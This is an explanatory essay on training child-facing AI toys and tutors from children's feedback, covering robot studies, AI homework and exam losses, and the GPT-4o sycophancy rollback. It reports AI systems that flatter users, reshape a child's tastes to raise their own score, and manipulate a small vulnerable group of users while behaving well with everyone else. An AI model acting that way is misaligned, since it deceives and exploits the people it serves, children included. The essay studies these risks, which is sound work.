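Most of the longitudinal studies measured broad traits, so they are little help in predicting how long a child will like dragon stories. A company can find out how long such preferences last by asking a sample of children again later. Suppose that each month 10% of the remaining dragon-story fans lose interest and none regain it. After three months, 73% of the original fans would still like the stories, and after a year 28% would. A reading app that asked every three months would have correct records for most of these children, but one that asked once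 a year would have outdated records for most of them by the time it asked again.

The simple learning rule that the French-speaking robot used reduces the influence of old feedback only when new feedback arrives. With a learning rate of 0.1, a mark keeps about 35% of its original influence after ten more marks. If the child puts the toy away at six and takes it out again at eight, the old marks will have lost no influence in between, and the toy will still follow the preferences she had at six. Designers who want old preferences to fade need to reduce their influence as time passes, as well as when new feedback arrives.

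How long a system should remember a preference also depends on what happens if the preference is out of date. Being thirsty, tired or cross lasts for hours, and a toy should forget it by the next morning. It could remember which jokes, games and story subjects a child likes for a few months. It could remember how far away the child wants it to stop for longer than that, because the child sees the distance every time and can change it with one press. A tutor should ask about a child's interest in a school subject again every year, before it narrows what it offers. The boy whose hearing aid whistles when his tutor reads aloud has told it about a need more than a taste, and it would be unkind to make him explain again every term.

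There is little reason for an AI system to infer a child's values or personality. A toy can tell better jokes without knowing how conscientious a child is. Values and personality are more stable than most of these preferences, which makes them tempting to store, but they are also what a company would most like to know if it wanted to influence a child.

### Picking up preferences from a machine

Children get many of their tastes from others, and people generally still consider those tastes genuine. In an experiment Leann Birch published in 1980, preschoolers who sat at lunch for several days with children who preferred a different vegetable tended to switch to that vegetable.

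Robots can influence children too. In a 2018 study, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues used a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Participants said which of three lines was as long as another line, after hearing the answers of three small humanoid robots. Sometimes the robots all gave the same wrong answer. The 43 children, aged 7 to 9, were right 87% of the time alone but 75% of the time with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. In a separate experiment, 60 adults tended to go along with a group of humans but not with the robots.

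Some of the children may have known the right answer and said the wrong one to avoid standing out. Judging a line's length also differs from stating a preference, because length can be measured. Another 2018 study, by Randi Williams and colleagues at MIT, came closer to the question of values. Children aged 4 to 10 talked with an internet-connected doll, which could change their judgements about whether a moral transgression was acceptable but did not persuade them to disobey an instruction. Neither study shows how long the influence lasted, and a single session is a poor model of living with a toy.

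Even a brief influence can distort children's feedback. If a toy says "I love this song! Do you?", a child who says yes may just be agreeing with the toy. A designer could measure this effect by having the toy praise a song to half the children, chosen at random, and play it to the rest without comment. If 80% of the first group and 55% of the second say they like it, the praise raised approval by 25 percentage points. It would be simpler to have the toy ask for the child's opinion before giving its own.

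Choosing can also create a preference where there was none. Alex Silver and colleagues reported in 2020 that infants aged 10 to 20 months, after picking one of two equally attractive toys, later avoided the one they had not picked. They did not do this when an adult chose for them. A system that asks a child to compare two games may therefore slightly change what she thinks of both.

### When changing a taste scores higher than serving it

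The researchers planned the influence in these experiments, but a learning system can start to influence people without anyone planning it. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues instead model preferences as changing over time, partly in response to what the system does. A system trained to increase a person's satisfaction over a long period can then raise its score by making her easier to satisfy.

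Suppose a companion toy can spend its time with a girl either making up stories or collecting virtual stickers. At the moment she enjoys stories at 6 points a week and stickers at 4. A week of stickers would change her taste, so that afterwards she enjoyed stickers at 9 points and stories at only 2. A week of stories would leave her taste as it is. If the toy's score is her enjoyment over two weeks, it gets

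stories in both weeks: 6 + 6 = 12

stickers in both weeks: 4 + 9 = 13

The toy scores higher by giving the girl what she likes less until her taste changes. Its lead is 1 point over two weeks and 151 over a year. The lead disappears if training counts only one week's enjoyment at a time, or if enjoyment in the second week counts for less than two-thirds as much as in the first (4 + 9d is more than 6 + 6d only when d is above 2/3). But even a toy trained on one week at a time could change her taste just as much, because if she had liked stickers slightly more from the beginning, it would have chosen them immediately.

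The result also depends on which version of the girl's taste supplies the points.

| Taste used to score both weeks | Stories | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the time | 12 | 13 |
| Her taste at the start | 12 | 8 |
| Her taste at the end | 12 | 18 |

Scoring by her starting taste protects her from the stickers, but it would also hold her to what she liked at six. Scoring by her final taste creates an even stronger incentive for the toy to change her. A stricter rule would allow the toy to influence her only if the result were at least as good by every taste she might come to have. That rule forbids the stickers, because by her starting taste they score 8 and the alternative scores 12.

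It would also stop a teacher from getting a boy to love books if, at the start, he would rather have had football cards. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring a system whose user's preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that it ruled out influence people might welcome.

Carroll and another group of colleagues had earlier tried a more practical approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They predicted how simulated users' preferences would change under a recommender system, compared this with changes they considered safe, and penalised the system for straying too far from them. In the simulations, this reduced manipulation while keeping users engaged. Safe changes are harder to choose for a child, whose tastes would shift a great deal anyway. A toy maker could get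 a rough idea by giving some families, chosen at random, a toy that divides its time evenly between games. If 30% of those children preferred stickers after a month, compared with 70% of children with the ordinary toy, then the ordinary toy probably caused the preference in more than half of the children in its group who preferred stickers.

### The child now or the adult later

If a system changes a child, someone has to decide whether the change was good, and the child may answer differently at six and at twenty. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as having a first child, change people so much that they cannot know beforehand what their new life will be like or rely on their present values to judge it. In Paul's best-known example, a person can choose to become a vampire. Her friends who have done it all say it is wonderful, but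 becoming vampires may have changed what they value, so it is hard to know how much to trust their advice.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. That works for an adult who decides for herself, but a girl whose toy replaces stories with stickers without telling her has no chance to ask that question.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves like members of a group making a joint decision. He argues that the person should give some weight to what each self values and choose the option with the highest weighted average. This seems a sensible way to decide whether a 15-year-old should keep playing the piano. She will probably still have a view on it at 30, and it would be strange to ignore either her present boredom or her later regret.

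Relying on later approval works less well for the toy, because the toy influences what the girl will prefer when she is older. If it keeps telling stories, she will still prefer stories, and if it switches to stickers, she will come to prefer stickers. She will be glad of the toy's choice in either case, so her later approval can't show which choice is better. Joel Feinberg noticed a similar circularity in raising children. Parents try to serve the interests of the adult their child will become, but those interests depend partly on how they raise the child.

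Approval of a change is useful evidence that the change was good only if approval would have been less likely had it been bad. Suppose 80% of adults are grateful for a childhood hobby that did them good and 40% are grateful for one that did not. An adult's gratitude then doubles the odds that the hobby was good. If a toy is so effective at winning approval that 90% are grateful for it whether or not it did them good, their gratitude does not change the odds.

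Later opinions are stronger evidence of a child's own preferences when the system influenced them less. A researcher could ask the girl after some months without the toy, tell her how it chose its games, and compare her answers with those of children whose toys never learned from them. If she still likes stickers after the months away and the explanation, the taste is hers in about the same sense as a taste for a vegetable she learned to like from her friends at lunch. Complaints deserve particular attention because a toy trained on approval pushes children towards being pleased with it. A 15-year-old who wishes it had kept telling her stories has reached that view despite the toy's influence.

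## Whether what children like is good for them

A child can have a stable preference that is entirely her own and still not benefit from having it satisfied. Researchers have to measure both liking and benefit in the same children to find out how often the two go together. A few have done this with robots that learned from children's facial expressions.

### Robots rewarded by children's faces

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (2016), put a furry robot called Tega, about the size of a teddy bear, in three preschool classrooms near Boston for two months. Children aged 3 to 5 played a tablet game with it, in which they helped a cartoon toucan travel to Spain. The toucan taught them Spanish words, and the robot reacted to how they were doing with a cheer, a laugh, a frustrated remark or a yawn. It learned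 which reaction to give from this score:

reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

Software estimated both quantities from the child's face. Valence (how pleasant her feelings seem) runs from −100 to 100, and engagement runs from 0 to 100. The formula has no term for learning. The robot's choice of reaction depended partly on whether the child's last answer was right, but a right answer added nothing to the robot's score.

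Gordon and colleagues compared nine children whose robots learned from this score with nine whose robots kept their original rules and mostly mirrored the child's mood. Between the first and last sessions, valence, the measure of the child's pleasure, rose by an average of 7 points in the first group and fell by 18 in the second. The formula gave engagement three times as much weight as valence, but the robot's gestures hardly affected engagement, except for the yawn, after which engagement fell and valence rose. A yawn therefore raised the score only if valence rose by more than three times as much as engagement fell.

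The children learned some Spanish, mainly the words that the game repeated most often. The robot apparently learned to keep small children cheerful, which is useful in a preschool, but Gordon and colleagues did not report whether children with the learning version picked up more Spanish than the others. The software also never detected a lasting bad mood in any child, so the robot had no chance to learn how to respond to an unhappy one.

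Three years later, a team that included two of the same researchers added learning to the score. Park, Grover and colleagues, in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, worked with 67 children aged 4 to 6 who were learning English or growing up with two languages. Over three months, Tega visited their schools and told each child stories from picture books, once a week for six to eight weeks. It asked questions along the way and then invited the child to retell the story. The robot learned how hard the words and grammar should be for each child from

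reward = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

The engagement score depended on whether the child answered the robot's question and how lively her face was, rated from 1 to 4 relative to her own usual range. If she answered, the score was 25 times her liveliness rating, or between 25 and 100. If she did not, it was between −100 and −25. A child who answered with a blank face therefore always scored higher than one who listened with a lively face but said nothing, which puts shy children at a disadvantage.

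The learning score depended on the child's retelling. It was −100 if she repeated no phrase from the sentence being scored, and 0 if she repeated one with familiar words and easy grammar. It was 50 if the phrase had either a new word or grammar at or above her level, and 100 if it had both. A child who answers in high excitement but retells nothing therefore scores 0 overall (half of 100 plus half of −100). So does a bored child who ignores the question and then repeats a difficult phrase. Park and colleagues included engagement partly to stop the robot from always choosing the hardest story.

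They compared 22 children who had this robot with 22 whose robot followed a fixed series of stories (two of whom moved away) and 23 who had no robot. Before and after, they tested the children on 25 unusual words, such as "donned", asking them to pick the right picture out of four. At the end, children with the personalised robot got 49% right, those with the fixed robot 39%, and those with no robot 25%, the score expected from guessing. Allowing for lucky guesses, the first group knew about eight of the words and the second about five.

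Wrist sensors also suggested that the children with the personalised robot were more engaged, and cameras showed them leaning forward more often while the robot told its story and while they retold it. The sensors measured skin changes that come with excitement, whether pleasant or not. The difference was already there during the greeting, when both versions of the robot behaved alike. The children may have been looking forward to their stories, or the groups may have differed from the start.

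The study by Park and colleagues is the best evidence from robots that a child can enjoy herself more and learn more at the same time. But the robot was rewarded directly for the children's learning as well as their engagement, so the study doesn't show that a system should aim at enjoyment. Park and colleagues had no group whose robot was rewarded for learning alone or for engagement alone, so they could not tell whether rewarding engagement helped the children learn, made no difference, or led them to learn slightly fewer words.

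Rewarding an AI system only for holding children's attention may not achieve even that. *Robofriend* (Glanz, Karpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic teddy bear, with a camera in its nose, that reads stories to a small group of children. After each page, it can praise them, scold them mildly, ask a question, wave its arms or read on. Its score rises when the children look towards it and falls when they fidget or make noise. The score does not depend on whether they understand the story. The bear pauses after its questions but does not process the answers.

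The score for looking is an average over the faces that the camera detects. If four children look straight at the bear, for 1 point each, and a fifth looks 60 degrees to one side, for half a point, the average is 0.9. If the fifth child gets bored and wanders off, the average rises to 1. The software counts the faces but doesn't use the count in the score. A child who bounces with delight or whispers to her friend about the wolf lowers the score.

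Glanz and colleagues knew that the bear might learn habits that were bad for children, such as constant scolding, so they required it to ask at least one question and wave at least once, and barred it from doing either twice in a row. None of these rules limits scolding. The researchers left to future work the questions of how children react and whether the bear can learn to engage them.

| Robot | What its score rewarded | What happened |
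|---|---|---|
| Tega in 2016 (Gordon and colleagues) | Pleasant and engaged faces | Children looked happier; no comparison of how much the groups learned |
| Tega in 2019 (Park and colleagues) | Answering, lively faces, and new language in retellings | Children seemed more engaged and learned more words |
| Robofriend (Glanz and colleagues) | Looking at the bear, sitting still and keeping quiet | No results with children |

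*The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (Rudenko, Rudenko and colleagues, 2024) reviewed dozens of studies and found that many had few participants and lasted a single session. Positive results, especially in healthcare, often rest on what children, parents and staff said they thought of the robot. Such studies are a good measure of whether children like a robot but a poor measure of whether it benefits them, so it is easy to mistake a robot children like for one that is good for them.

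### Better practice, worse exams

Mathematics makes the comparison easier, because students can practise with help and then take an exam without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Each of four 90-minute lessons began with ordinary teaching, after which students practised in one of three ways and then took an exam without any help. One group practised with their textbook and notes. The second used GPT Base, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which had the same underlying model but was also given the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to offer hints instead of answers.

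Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, describes how the students thought they had done.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score | Students' own impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | (baseline) | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | Had learned as much as the others |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | Had done better than the others |

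The GPT Base students did not notice their loss. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. A company that asked them after each lesson how much they had learned would not have detected the loss.

Still, the same question would have helped the company choose between its two products. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better, students with GPT Base did not, and GPT Tutor was in fact the better tutor. Although the students misjudged how each tutor compared with a textbook, their impressions ranked the two tutors correctly. This is only a rough guide to how they would have rated the tutors, since each student used only one and none were asked to compare them.

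The students' behaviour would have been much more misleading feedback than their opinions. Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it, although its answers were right only about half the time. A system trained to grant such requests would become more like GPT Base. Chatbots now make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so a student who copies today would get better marks on practice exercises and have even less reason to suspect a problem.

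Researchers have since found a similar pattern outside experiments. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China, about 80% of whom had started using AI by June 2025. They compared each student's scores before and after starting to use AI with the scores of students who never did. After six months, homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The losses reached 24% in the high school entrance exam and 18% in the college entrance exam, though they took about two years to appear in full.

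Students chose whether to use AI, so some may have turned to it just as they began to struggle for other reasons. Differences among the AI users make this less likely to explain the whole loss. About four in five of them finished their homework unusually fast and did well on it, as if they were handing it over to the AI, and they accounted for most of the loss. AI users who spent as long on homework as everyone else did about as well in exams as non-users, and had not been stronger students beforehand.

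A homework app rewarded for high homework marks and quick completion, or for popularity, would have looked like a great success in that county. Its designers could have seen a problem in the monthly exam results, but they would have had to wait two years to learn how much students' results suffered in the exams that decide where they go next.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in students' habits across age groups, using records from ALEKS, an American maths program. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but not a problem that requires dragging points around a graph. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. It fell by 9% among middle-school students and did not detectably change among fifth graders (about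 10 years old).

Rismanchian and colleagues inferred AI use from these times, and their evidence on learning comes from college placement tests. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60% of word problems right, they would now get about 53%. For children under 11, who may not yet use chatbots much on their own, these findings are little more than a warning about what could happen.

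### A chatbot that talks like a friend

An exam can't show how a chatbot should speak to a 12-year-old who has had a bad day. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, to read two short conversations. In both, a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot talks like a friend and tells the student, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". The other is kind but more formal, and mentions that AI does not have feelings. Both encourage the student to speak to the group again.

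Kim and colleagues then asked which chatbot each person preferred. They excluded people who were unsure or wanted neither, leaving 253 adolescents and 264 parents.

| Preferred | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| The friend-like chatbot | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| The one that stressed it was not human | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

The adolescents liked and trusted the friend-like chatbot more and felt closer to it, but they did not rate it as significantly more helpful. A developer who asked them "Was this helpful?" would therefore have learned something different from one who asked "Which do you like?"

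The adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the more formal one, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. But their anxiety was about average for American children. They averaged 51 on a scale where the average is 50 and most people score between 40 and 60. The adolescents who preferred the formal chatbot averaged 45, so the difference in anxiety is mostly due to a group of only about 35 who were less anxious than average.

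The link is also only a correlation. Anxious children may look for warmth more, talking to chatbots may have made some of them more anxious, or something else may explain both. The participants only read transcripts, so the study doesn't show whether a month with the friend-like chatbot would leave a lonely child happier, or less likely to call a friend. Kim and colleagues think the chatbot could comfort such children but also make them rely on it too much.

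### Parents as substitute raters

People who distrust children's ratings often suggest asking their parents instead. The choice formula shows how much difference this would make here. With β at 1, and leaving out people who liked both chatbots equally, the reward gap in favour of the friend-like one is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two shares:

adolescents: ln(66.8 / 13.8) = 1.58

parents: ln(53.4 / 28.8) = 0.62

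Both gaps are positive, so a reward model fitted to the parents' choices would still favour the friend-like style, though less strongly than one fitted to the adolescents' choices. Counting each "both equally" answer as half a vote for each style shrinks the gaps to about 1.2 and 0.5, but both remain positive. Both calculations leave out the 27 adolescents and 16 parents who did not want to talk to either chatbot, although their opinion may be the most important in the study.

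Further training could remove most of the remaining difference between the two groups. Training that works perfectly multiplies the chatbot's odds of using the friend-like style by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the usual penalty for moving too far from the earlier version. Suppose the chatbot began by using each style half the time. With λ at 1, it would end up using the friend-like style 83% of the time if it learned from adolescents and 65% if it learned from parents, which matches how often each group chose that style. With λ at 0.2, the rate would rise to more than 99.9% with adolescents and to 96% with parents. About a third of the parents who had a preference wanted the other style, but their children would hardly ever see it.

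Parents' milder preference for the friend-like style would matter more if the developer also applied a penalty of its own. Suppose it deducts 1 point whenever the chatbot claims to care about the user. The friend-like style would still score higher by 0.58 points with adolescents as raters, but lower by 0.38 with parents as raters. For any deduction between 0.62 and 1.58 points, the choice of raters would decide which chatbot children get, even though both groups prefer the friend-like style.

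These parents may not be typical. Kim and colleagues recruited them through an online research platform, and 52% had used a companion app such as Replika. The paper also describes their task both as choosing a chatbot for their child and as choosing one for their own lives. If some parents thought they were choosing for themselves, their answers show what adults enjoy rather than what parents would want for a 12-year-old.

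A more basic problem is that the parents judged the same few friendly lines on a screen as their children did. Parents have an advantage over a stranger because they see what happens afterwards. A mother knows whether her son is sleeping, still goes to football, or has stopped telling her things. Developers who want parents' judgement would do better to ask parents about these things after a month than to show them two transcripts.

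Professional tutors could also give feedback in place of children. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which tutors checked each message that LearnLM, an AI model designed for teaching, wrote to students learning maths. The tutors approved the vast majority without changing a word. Tutors are better than children at judging whether a hint gives too much away, but they also approve messages before anyone knows what the student will remember. The trial did not measure longer-term learning.

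### When ChatGPT learned to flatter

OpenAI has described what can happen when users' ratings gain influence. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please people at the expense of truth or good advice.

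The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery back. In the earlier example of a tutor scored on approval and learning, the game-like version likewise won once approval had enough weight. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no test separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

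Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Users' approval therefore influenced the outcome twice, in training and in the decision to release. OpenAI had no test designed to catch flattery before launch.

OpenAI did not say how many of the ratings came from teenagers. Adults presumably gave many of them, so excluding minors would probably not have solved the problem.

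In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. It would do less for the Turkish students, who never realised that GPT Base had set them back, because people can only complain about harm that they notice and trace to the chatbot.

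Other research supports the idea that ratings can encourage flattery. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five leading AI assistants were all sycophantic, and that the preference data used for training tended to favour replies that matched the user's views. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI Systems* (2026) suggests that this may happen because the training process receives the same low number whether people dislike a reply because it is wrong or because it makes them uncomfortable. A girl who is told that her essay has no argument may press thumbs-down because the comment makes her uncomfortable, and a chatbot that learns from her may stop mentioning missing arguments.

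Ratings may not be the only cause of flattery. A chatbot can give in to a user because the user's claim strongly sways it, or because it held its own answer weakly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that common tests don't distinguish between the two, and that the later stages of training mostly affect how firmly a model holds its answers. If so, developers could reduce flattery partly by training models to stick to correct answers. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and Khashabi in which casual objections swayed models more than formal ones, even when the casual objections included no reasons. Children's objections are usually casual, so an otherwise reliable tutor might abandon a correct answer when a child just says "nah, it's 12".

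Average ratings can also hide a problem that affects only a few people. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In some simulations, only 2% of users responded well to manipulation, and the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. No one has shown this with real children. But if a few very lonely adolescents reward a chatbot for telling them it is their only friend, the company will not find out from its overall scores or from tests on typical users.

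Developers can test for flattery without asking anyone what they like. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses several such tests at different stages of training. In one, a model reads someone's account of a quarrel and judges who was in the wrong, then does the same with the roles reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is flattering them, because its verdicts contradict each other. A company could easily adapt this test for children by writing up a fight between two sisters from each side.

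### Where liking and benefit go together

What students like is sometimes good for them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. Those with AI enjoyed learning more than those without, and scored higher on tests taken without AI, immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking things up.

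The gains lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them. Both groups may have enjoyed using it, so their enjoyment might not have distinguished them. College students seem about evenly split between these two uses. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

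Whether students' feelings match how much they learn can depend on which teaching methods are being compared, as two experiments with physics students at Harvard show. Greg Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that students learned more, and felt more engaged, with a carefully designed AI tutor than in a class with group problem-solving. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues reported that students learned more in that sort of class than from polished lectures, but felt that they had learned more from the lectures. A system trained on students' feelings would have chosen the better method, the AI tutor, in the first experiment, but would have chosen the lectures in the second, even though students learned less from them.

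What students like seems most likely to be good for them when they have to do the useful part to get the enjoyable part. Park and colleagues' robot came close to this, because the children's turn to tell the story was part of the fun. What students like and what helps them differ when the enjoyable part is avoiding work, as with GPT Base, or when the work itself feels like failure, as it can after ten minutes stuck on a physics problem. Rudenko and colleagues mention studies in which robot tutors improved learning by timing breaks well. A child who asks for a break may well need one, even if she is a poor judge of whether she needs more practice with fractions.

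In many cases, the enjoyment is most of the benefit. If a six-year-old laughs at a toy's jokes, nobody needs to test her a week later to find out whether the jokes were good for her.

For everything else, a company can measure how well liking predicts benefit before it relies on ratings. It could randomly assign children to different versions of a tutor, then record how much each group liked its version and how it did in a later exam. Suppose that the versions' average exam scores have a standard deviation of 4 marks and a correlation of 0.3 with how much children liked them. If both follow a bell curve, picking the best liked of 10 versions will raise exam scores by about 2 marks on average, and picking the best liked of 100 will raise them by about 3. So even a weak positive correlation is useful, but if the correlation is −0.3, scores will fall by the same amounts, and will fall further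 the more versions the company chooses from.

The company would need to check again that the version children like most is good for them. Among ordinary tutors, children may prefer the ones that explain things clearly, and those are good for them. But if the company picks the most popular of a hundred versions, it may get one that children like because it gives away the answers.
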